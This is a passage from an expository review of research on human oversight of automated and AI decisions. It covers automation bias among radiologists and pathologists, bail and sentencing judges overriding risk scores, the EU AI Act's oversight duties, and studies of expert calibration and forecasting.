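Radiologists can also follow an AI's suggestions when they are obviously wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they took to be an AI. The suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The table gives the share of correct ratings, and the last column combines the cases with correct and incorrect suggestions.

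| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | All 40 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have produced the right rating 70% of the time, so the very experienced radiologists roughly matched the system and the inexperienced ones did worse. The figures do not include either group's ratings of the same images without help, so some of the errors may have been due to difficult images rather than wrong suggestions. Older research made that comparison and found that wrong prompts from detection software caused readers to miss cancers they had spotted unaided.

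People may be reacting to advice in general more than to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias in 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need before certain genetic tests. They did this first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In each session, half the images had a time limit. The estimates came from a real AI that was highly accurate on about half the images and prone to substantial errors on the rest.

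The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

That 7% could understate or overstate the problem. It is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong on 20% of the images and the experts initially right on half of those, 7% of all estimates would mean that the experts gave in to the AI in 70% of the cases where it could have misled them. But Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

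In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate, whereas people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, which is correct, and the AI estimates 40%. Averaging the two gives 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. Equal weighting is sensible when two independent sources are about equally good, so an expert can make this mistake while following a reasonable rule. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI. They did not switch to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, their errors were larger.

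One proposed remedy is for the system to withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who used such a system with clinicians who received its advice on every case. Withholding advice reduced the overall harm from bad advice, but clinicians then missed more patients who had the condition. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

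### What experience changes

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues also found that both experts and novices accept wrong advice, but novices do so more. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) describe that review and report their own comparison of 11 physicians with 10 medical students on children's forearm fractures, using a system that was wrong in a quarter of the cases. They conclude that only the students relied too much on the version of the system that let users test their own ideas. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), so it adds little to the larger studies.

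On this evidence, automation bias mainly affects inexperienced people, though it is also common among experts. Overruling good advice is more strongly linked to expertise, but the evidence for that link comes largely from the 2019 study of experts and algorithms. Experiments with wrong advice cannot settle the matter, because participants score well by resisting the advice, whatever their reason.

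Overriding an automated system more often does not necessarily improve accuracy. In the earlier example, the system is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer disagrees with it on 20 and is right on 8 of those. A timid reviewer who gives way in nine disagreements out of ten, whoever is right, fixes about 0.8 errors and spoils 1.2 correct answers, which leaves 89.6 cases correct. A bolder reviewer who gives way half the time fixes 4 and spoils 6, which leaves 88. The bolder reviewer would look much better in an experiment on automation bias because they accept fewer wrong answers, but they make the system less accurate.

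Real experts differ from novices in knowledge as well as boldness, but even a knowledgeable reviewer has little room to improve on a good system. The system here makes only 10 errors, so a reviewer can be right in at most 10 disagreements. If the bolder reviewer disagreed with the system 12 times, 8 of them on its errors, and gave way half the time, the reviewer would fix 4 errors, spoil 2 correct answers and raise the score to 92.

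### Choosing the cases and the reviewers

Experts asked to review automated decisions may also start by making the decisions themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had graded university tests in computer science or psychology. They were students, doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's grade.

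Grading first and comparing afterwards prevents the AI's grade from influencing the grader's opinion, but it saves no time, and the participants found it inefficient and frustrating. They later suggested concentrating on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some looked for points that the AI had awarded unfairly, while others worried more about harsh grading, so two overseers might have corrected the same AI in opposite directions. Faas and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their study of 12 people shows what experts may do but is too small to show how often they do it.

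One purpose of *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) is to direct reviewers to the cases where they are most useful. Sinha and Pandey, who work for Docyt, analysed six months of records from the company's accounting platform. An AI assigned financial transactions to categories, and 483 professional bookkeepers together reviewed its work 541,621 times. The reviews were part of the bookkeepers' ordinary work, not an experiment. The bookkeepers confirmed the AI's answer in 71% of reviews and changed it in 29%.

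Sinha and Pandey argue that a reviewer's value depends on calibration, by which they mean correcting the system when, and only when, it is wrong. That is closer to what this reference calls resolution. They inferred how decisive the bookkeepers were from review times, steady behaviour and how rarely people revised their own work, and never asked them how confident they were. They counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later reversed it.

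Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own work, Sinha and Pandey found one group whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time and an "overconfident" group whose corrections survived only 5.2% of the time. The overconfident group looked slightly more expert on the behavioural measures. The contrast in survival is less striking than it seems, because Sinha and Pandey used survival to sort people into the groups. The overconfident group must also have made very few corrections. At least 98.5% of corrections survived at every level of experience, so if the figures cover the same work, this group made no more than about 1.6% of all corrections, or around four for each bookkeeper and client.

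Newcomers' corrections survived as often as those of people with more than 16 weeks on a client's books. Practice did not seem to improve the corrections, but the survival rate started near 99%, which left little room for improvement. The rate also misses some errors, because colleagues who share a mistaken rule will not reverse one another's mistakes.

The study's most direct test of reviewers' value goes against its main argument. Sinha and Pandey estimated how much each of 120 bookkeeper-and-client pairs contributed to the AI's later accuracy. Only the number of reviews predicted a pair's contribution, while calibration did not. They explain that the AI learns from a majority vote, which one person rarely changes. Keeping only the group they rated as best calibrated raised survival from 98.4% to 99.0%, so the evidence that calibrated reviewers are more valuable is weak.

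Their results on choosing which cases to review are more convincing. They trained a second model to predict which of the AI's answers a bookkeeper would change. Bookkeepers had changed 92.5% of the answers in the fifth of transactions that this model rated most doubtful. The other four-fifths contained 29% of all corrections, whereas sorting by the AI's own stated confidence left 36% there. A reviewer who sees mostly errors can overrule the AI freely, because there are few correct answers to spoil. At 92.5% errors, the ratio h/f needs to exceed only about 0.08.

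Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, given how the radiologists used the AI, the best arrangement would leave most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI help.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a way to find the cases where a physician's judgment can improve an algorithm's prediction. They sort patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can separate the sick from the healthy, and then check whether physicians' judgments can. Suppose half of one such group is ill. The algorithm's best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a physician correctly diagnoses 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, predicting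 an 80% chance for the patients the physician calls ill and 20% for the others cuts the error to 0.16.

In an X-ray task, physicians were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A method based on past outcomes could identify those patients in advance, so physicians did not have to know when to overrule the algorithm. The method needs a record of physicians' independent judgments alongside the true diagnoses, which becomes hard to collect once all physicians see the algorithm's answer first.

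## Human review in practice and in law

Reviewers in an experiment know they are being scored, and their mistakes harm nobody. When a court judge overrules a risk score, the decision sends someone to jail or lets them go home. Records of such decisions are better evidence of what review achieves in practice, but they are harder to interpret because the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

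### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason.

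The records cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of them, but judges released 54% of those defendants. They also overrode 12% of its recommendations to release. Altogether, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records don't show who would have done so if released. That makes it impossible simply to count how often the algorithm's choices would have gone wrong. Angelova and colleagues solved this with the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at about the same time to judges more or less at random. The judges saw similar defendants but released very different shares of them, from about 70% to over 95%. The method has three steps:

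1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released, and fit a line through the judges.
2. Read the line at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free, which is what the algorithm would have done with that cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

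The last step distinguishes a judge's skill from strictness. A judge who merely wants to release fewer people, and detains those with the highest scores, will match the algorithm exactly. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse than the algorithm.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm; the average rate was about 16%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The journal version (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) also gives 90%.

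They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, but this is much less certain. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants overall, these figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and the judges would have been detaining riskier people on average.

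The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome beyond that, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result was similar when they counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. But the result depends on the random assignment. Without it, the records would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. Lenders face the same problem of missing outcomes when they check their loan officers, since they learn about defaults only on the loans they grant.

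### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classified judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise, so even a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse counts as high-skill. As a group, however, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above.

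The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with eight characteristics tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. Skill was fairly stable. Judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64, after an adjustment for statistical noise.

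To find out where the skill came from, Angelova and colleagues modeled the decisions of high-skill and low-skill judges separately, using only information the algorithm also had. The two models led to almost the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

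Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers, such as a report that a defendant had threatened a witness. They also overreacted to striking events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed.

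Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' advantage. They more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems as a condition of release, and these measures may themselves have reduced misconduct. If so, ranking defendants by risk cannot reproduce that part of the advantage.

### Hiring, medicine and sentencing

Other professionals' records are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. In medicine, Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. The two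 medical studies concern written guidelines, not automated systems. In child welfare, some research suggests that caseworkers who override a risk score may improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities.

A reviewer may also overrule a system because the two have different aims. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just either side of the cutoff for a recommendation against incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but judges still incarcerated more than half of the defendants who had the recommendation.

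Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose risk scores were high because youth is one of the best predictors of future crime. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since young people seem less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

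If a study scored these judges only on reoffending, their leniency would count as error. This is less of a problem for the bail judges, whose only lawful aim was to limit misconduct. Some may still have pursued other aims, and Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions. But Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education or seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Sympathy for one type of defendant therefore explains little of the result.

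### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendment, requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

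- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For high-risk systems in general, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

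These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems that are not part of a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to the following dates.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
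| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use by the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already in use by then | Only if their design changes significantly |

Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, but not the opposite error of relying on it too little. Most of the bail judges made that second error with an algorithm that was better than they were, and a warning about automation bias could make such reviewers worse. The duty to understand what a system can do would help them only if it included learning how their own overrides had turned out.

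Regulators may also find it hard to tell whether an organisation complies. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether a reviewer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. An organisation can easily prove that its staff attended a course on automation bias, but to prove that they notice errors afterwards, it needs cases where the right answer is known.

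### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises his case, which draws on 41 policy documents from around the world. People often accept a system's wrong outputs and override right ones, although the rules assume they can recognise and correct its errors. Neither training nor information about the system's confidence helps reliably. Human review therefore offers weak protection while making a flawed system look acceptable. Like other critics, Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often adopt a system because human experts make too many mistakes, and then appoint the same experts to supervise it.

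Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an institution to have evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before it relies on them to do so. The public would also have a say beforehand in whether the institution uses the system at all.

The first half of Green's argument has a lot of support. Reviewers lowered accuracy in several experiments, and most of the bail judges did the same in real cases. The second half, that review legitimises bad systems, is about how officials and the public react, so studies of accuracy cannot test it. The bail court is also a poor example of it, because the algorithm there was more accurate than the typical judge. Green's objection applies best where the system performs badly and officials approved it because a person would check its decisions.

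Poorly designed review can also leave the reviewer to take the blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. An official who has 15 seconds to review each case would be in this position.

### Replies to Green

Defenders of human review say that reviewers know things the system doesn't, can correct unfair decisions, and carry responsibility for the result. A reviewer can do all of this without being more accurate than the system overall.

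The high-skill bail judges support the point about knowledge, as do the physicians whose judgment improved an algorithm's predictions for some patients. But the low-skill judges had the same reports and used the extra information badly, so giving reviewers information the system lacks does not guarantee better decisions. An organisation could instead add the useful facts to the system, or allow overrides only on grounds that have proved reliable.

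Fairness is a stronger reply because it does not depend on prediction. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants applied a principle that was not part of the risk score, and making the score more accurate would not have added it. Reviewers can also introduce unfairness. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. In the bail study, after Angelova and colleagues adjusted for differences in risk, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The more accurate judges tended to be in this group.

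People can contest a decision only if someone listens to them. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from jail and the judge typically asking no questions. A judge was formally in charge, but defendants had little chance to challenge the score.

Responsibility is the hardest of the three to assess. Sterz and colleagues argue that reviewers are morally responsible only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and control their own actions. They add that effective oversight also requires the right intentions. On this view, an organisation can't make an overworked or uninformed reviewer responsible by putting their name on the decision, so the appeal to responsibility still faces Green's objection that the rules ask for more than people can do.

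Holding reviewers to account also doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who followed it would get less blame if the defendant reoffended. If officials trust an algorithm because judges check it, and judges follow it to avoid blame, neither the algorithm nor the judge provides much of a safeguard.

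Some kinds of oversight may work even where routine overrides do not. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its individual errors, and combining human and machine judgment to get a better result than either alone. The bail study tests the last, which is the most demanding. It does not show whether the judges would have noticed if the algorithm had broken down and begun to recommend release for everyone.

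### Judging a review by agreement or confidence

An organisation without outcome data may check its reviewers by how closely they agree, but this can reveal little about their accuracy. In the bail records, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and both groups were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. An auditor comparing these patterns would have found the two groups very similar, even though the high-skill judges did better than the algorithm and the low-skill judges did worse. Each defendant saw only one judge, so the records can't be used to measure how often two judges would have agreed about the same person.

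Agreement can rise as a check gets weaker. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches 1,000 people to a watchlist, and two officers check every match. Each officer wrongly confirms 200 of the matches.

| The two officers' errors | False matches that both confirm | Share of cases on which they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 40 | 68% |
| The second officer repeats 80% of the first officer's errors | 160 | 92% |

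The officers who agree more often also let through four times as many false matches. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately, which prevents one from copying the other. But a second opinion, like averaging, removes only the errors that the two people don't share, so it doesn't help if both learned the same mistaken rule.

Past results are a better guide than agreement. Bail judges whose misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm's, was 1 point higher than a colleague's in the first half of the records had a relative rate about 0.7 points higher in the second half, on average. But Angelova and colleagues caution that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably who is good. A typical judge in their data had about 600 cases, so an organisation with fewer cases per reviewer would find it even harder to identify its good reviewers.

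Review by overconfident experts can still be worthwhile, depending on how overconfident they are and whether they can tell their stronger objections from their weaker ones. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a system on 100 yes-or-no cases, which fall into five groups of 20. The reviewer's true chance of being right is 10%, 30%, 45%, 70% and 90% in the five groups respectively. The reviewer overestimates every chance by the same number of percentage points, with estimates capped at 100%, and overrules the system whenever the estimate is above 50%.

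| Overconfidence | Cases overruled | Net gain in correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | +24 |
| 9 points | 60 | +22 |
| 25 points | 80 | +14 |
| 45 points | 100 | −2 |

If this reviewer is overconfident by 9 points, about as much as the French doctors in the headache study, they lose only 2 of the 24 extra correct decisions. The additional cases they overrule are close calls, where either answer is almost equally likely to be right. But a reviewer who had a 45% chance of being right in each of the 100 cases would, with the same overconfidence, overrule every time, for a net loss of 10 correct decisions.

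Nobody measured the bail judges' confidence, so their poor results are not direct evidence of overconfidence. The low-skill judges did not override the algorithm more often than the high-skill judges, which suggests that overconfidence was not the main difference between them. All the judges may have been equally overconfident, with only some knowing enough to benefit from their overrides. Overconfidence better explains the hiring managers' results, since those who overrode most often made the worst hires.

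## When experts' confidence is accurate, and what improves it

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its failures, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The cases must be regular enough for cues to predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean. A stock picker gets feedback every day, but prices have hardly any regular patterns to learn. A bail judge may see fairly regular cases but never learns what the detained defendants would have done if released.

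Feedback seems to matter for confidence as well as skill. Shanteau concluded in a 1992 analysis, summarised in Panko's *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), that experts are usually poorly calibrated unless they regularly get detailed information about their mistakes. Experience alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers, for example, see many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and their confidence about the game is no better calibrated than a layperson's.

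People who build spreadsheets rarely test them afterwards, so they seldom learn about their mistakes. Panko describes a study in which nine highly experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets. They were "quite confident" on average, but 63% of the spreadsheets contained errors and every developer made at least one. In Panko's own experiment, students working alone estimated an 18% chance, on average, that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. Partial feedback can even raise confidence, because people who catch some errors as they work may conclude they are good at catching errors.

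### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They state a probability of rain, find out the next day whether it rained, and repeat this hundreds of times a year. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American data that forecasters can give reliable, or well-calibrated, probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures.

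Moore and colleagues report that these forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.13 when predicting the next day's rain. In its common form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.13 is less impressive than it looks, because where it rains on 15% of days, someone who answers 15% every day also scores about 0.13. The match between stated probabilities and how often it rains is better evidence of calibration.

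Expert bridge players are the other standard example of experts whose confidence is accurate. In bridge, one pair of players makes a contract to win at least a certain number of rounds. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked players to estimate their chances of making their contracts. The experts were extremely well calibrated and the less experienced players were overconfident, according to Sieck and Arkes (2005) in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*.

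Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. Contracts the players thought almost certain to succeed did so only about 75% of the time, while those they thought almost hopeless succeeded about 40% of the time. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 złoty each, depending on how accurate their predictions were. The prizes made no difference, which suggests that the players weren't simply careless, although the sums were small and few players could win them.

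These amateurs also learned after every deal whether the contract had succeeded, so prompt feedback was not enough to calibrate them. Keren's experts may have learned more from the same feedback because they analysed each hand in more detail. The amateurs' calibration may also have suffered because players rarely put a number on their chances. Without one, they can't score their judgments as they could a weather forecaster's published probabilities, or learn from a failed contract that "almost certain" should have meant 75%. But Keren's experts presumably didn't use numbers in their ordinary play either.

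Good calibration on single contracts may not extend to other predictions about the same game. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) reports that competitive bridge players were overconfident when predicting their results for a whole session. Yet they received feedback after each one, remembered their past results without bias and knew how good they were compared with other players.

### Feedback that changes behaviour

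Sieck and Arkes tested whether feedback could reduce overconfidence and make people more willing to use good advice. Students and university employees played a lawyer assessing potential jurors. For each juror, participants read five facts from a real survey, such as the person's age and how often they attended religious services, then predicted whether that person thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. Most participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. Participants knew that the equation was right for 77% of the people in the data used to build it. It was right for 74% of new people.

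In the first experiment, some participants learned after each of 120 predictions whether it was right. They then judged 60 more jurors without feedback and were about as overconfident as people who had never received feedback. Participants with access to the equation looked at its prediction in well under half the cases. They were about 76% confident and 65% accurate. They would have been right 70% of the time if they had used only the juror's opinion of premarital sex.

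Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback said 49% and the others said 61%, but the true figure was about 25% for both groups. A similar mistake would be serious for someone reviewing automated decisions, because a reviewer affects the result only by disagreeing with the system.

In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes paid participants and showed some of them a graph of their average confidence and accuracy, with separate figures for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. This calibration feedback had no clear effect. Sieck and Arkes suspect that people dismissed the results as a run of tricky cases or soon forgot them.

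The third experiment made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the graph, participants had to enter their average confidence and accuracy from memory, and say whether they should raise or lower their confidence and by how much. They could not continue until they had answered correctly. They then judged 60 more jurors, this time with access to the equation.

| Measure | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
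| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where participants looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

Overconfidence fell because participants became more accurate, not because they became less confident. The feedback helped mainly by leading them to consult the equation, which was more accurate than they were. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from about 75% to 71%, but accuracy was below 60%, so most of the overconfidence remained. Resolution didn't improve either, as confidence in both groups was only about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Participants who received the enhanced feedback still believed they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, when they had been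 right in about 20%.

None of the participants were experts, but Sieck and Arkes describe similar behaviour among professionals. When an accurate equation for detecting heart disease became optional in one emergency department, doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients. In another study, more confident financial analysts relied less on a forecasting aid. In an experiment on baseball, researchers gave people a rule that picked the winner of an annual award about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball used the rule less, were more confident and made worse choices. These studies didn't manipulate knowledge or confidence, so they can't show that either caused people to neglect the advice.

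### Training in a forecasting tournament

The geopolitical tournament that Moore and colleagues studied tested calibration over a much longer period. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made almost 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organisers left out events that seemed very likely or very unlikely. The volunteers were well educated and followed the news closely, but Moore and colleagues did not select them for expertise in the topics.

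On average, forecasters gave a probability of 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time. But forecasts made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those made with 95% confidence.

Confidence and accuracy rose together as each question's closing date approached. Oskamp's participants, by contrast, became more confident as they read more of a case history but hardly more accurate. The results may differ because the passage of time itself makes many political outcomes easier to predict as a deadline approaches, whereas extra details about a person's life may not help at all.

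Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training encouraged them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where appropriate, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a quiz with feedback on their confidence.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
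| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. The benefit of the one-hour training course lasted throughout the forecasting year, but it was only about 2 points because even the untrained forecasters working alone were not very overconfident. Tetlock's political experts had been overconfident by about 12 points.

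The tournament can't show why the forecasters were so well calibrated. They were well calibrated from the beginning, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers, which is evidence against feedback as the explanation. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question weren't clearly better either. The forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, and they knew that their scores would appear on a leaderboard. Unlike television pundits, they had little to gain from bold claims. They had also volunteered for a demanding hobby, so the same training might affect ordinary professionals differently.

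### Choosing experts by reputation

An organisation can also try to choose experts with trustworthy judgment, and many rely on reputation to do this. Burgman and colleagues tested reputation in six workshops with 123 experts in Australia and New Zealand, who answered between five and ten factual questions about their own field. Experts' ratings of themselves correlated strongly (0.85) with their colleagues' ratings of them. Experts with more years of experience also received higher ratings.

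These ratings did not correlate reliably with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the experts discussed the questions. Before discussion, the better-regarded experts were somewhat more accurate in four workshops and somewhat less accurate in the other two.

Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a real but modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. The average published correlation between status and accuracy, with larger workshops weighted more heavily, is about 0.18. On the usual assumptions, this means the better regarded of two experts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a test of five to ten questions measures skill imprecisely. Choosing experts by reputation is therefore probably only slightly better than choosing them at random.

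Discussion helped more. Participants saw one another's answers, questioned the reasoning behind them and then answered again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. The group's average answers after discussion were usually at least as accurate as those its most respected member had given beforehand, though this comparison favours the group because only its answers benefited from the discussion.

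### Weighting experts by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, and Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, explain how it works:

1. Analysts collect test questions from the experts' own field, with answers that they know or will soon learn. An average panel has 11 experts and 14 test questions.
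2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
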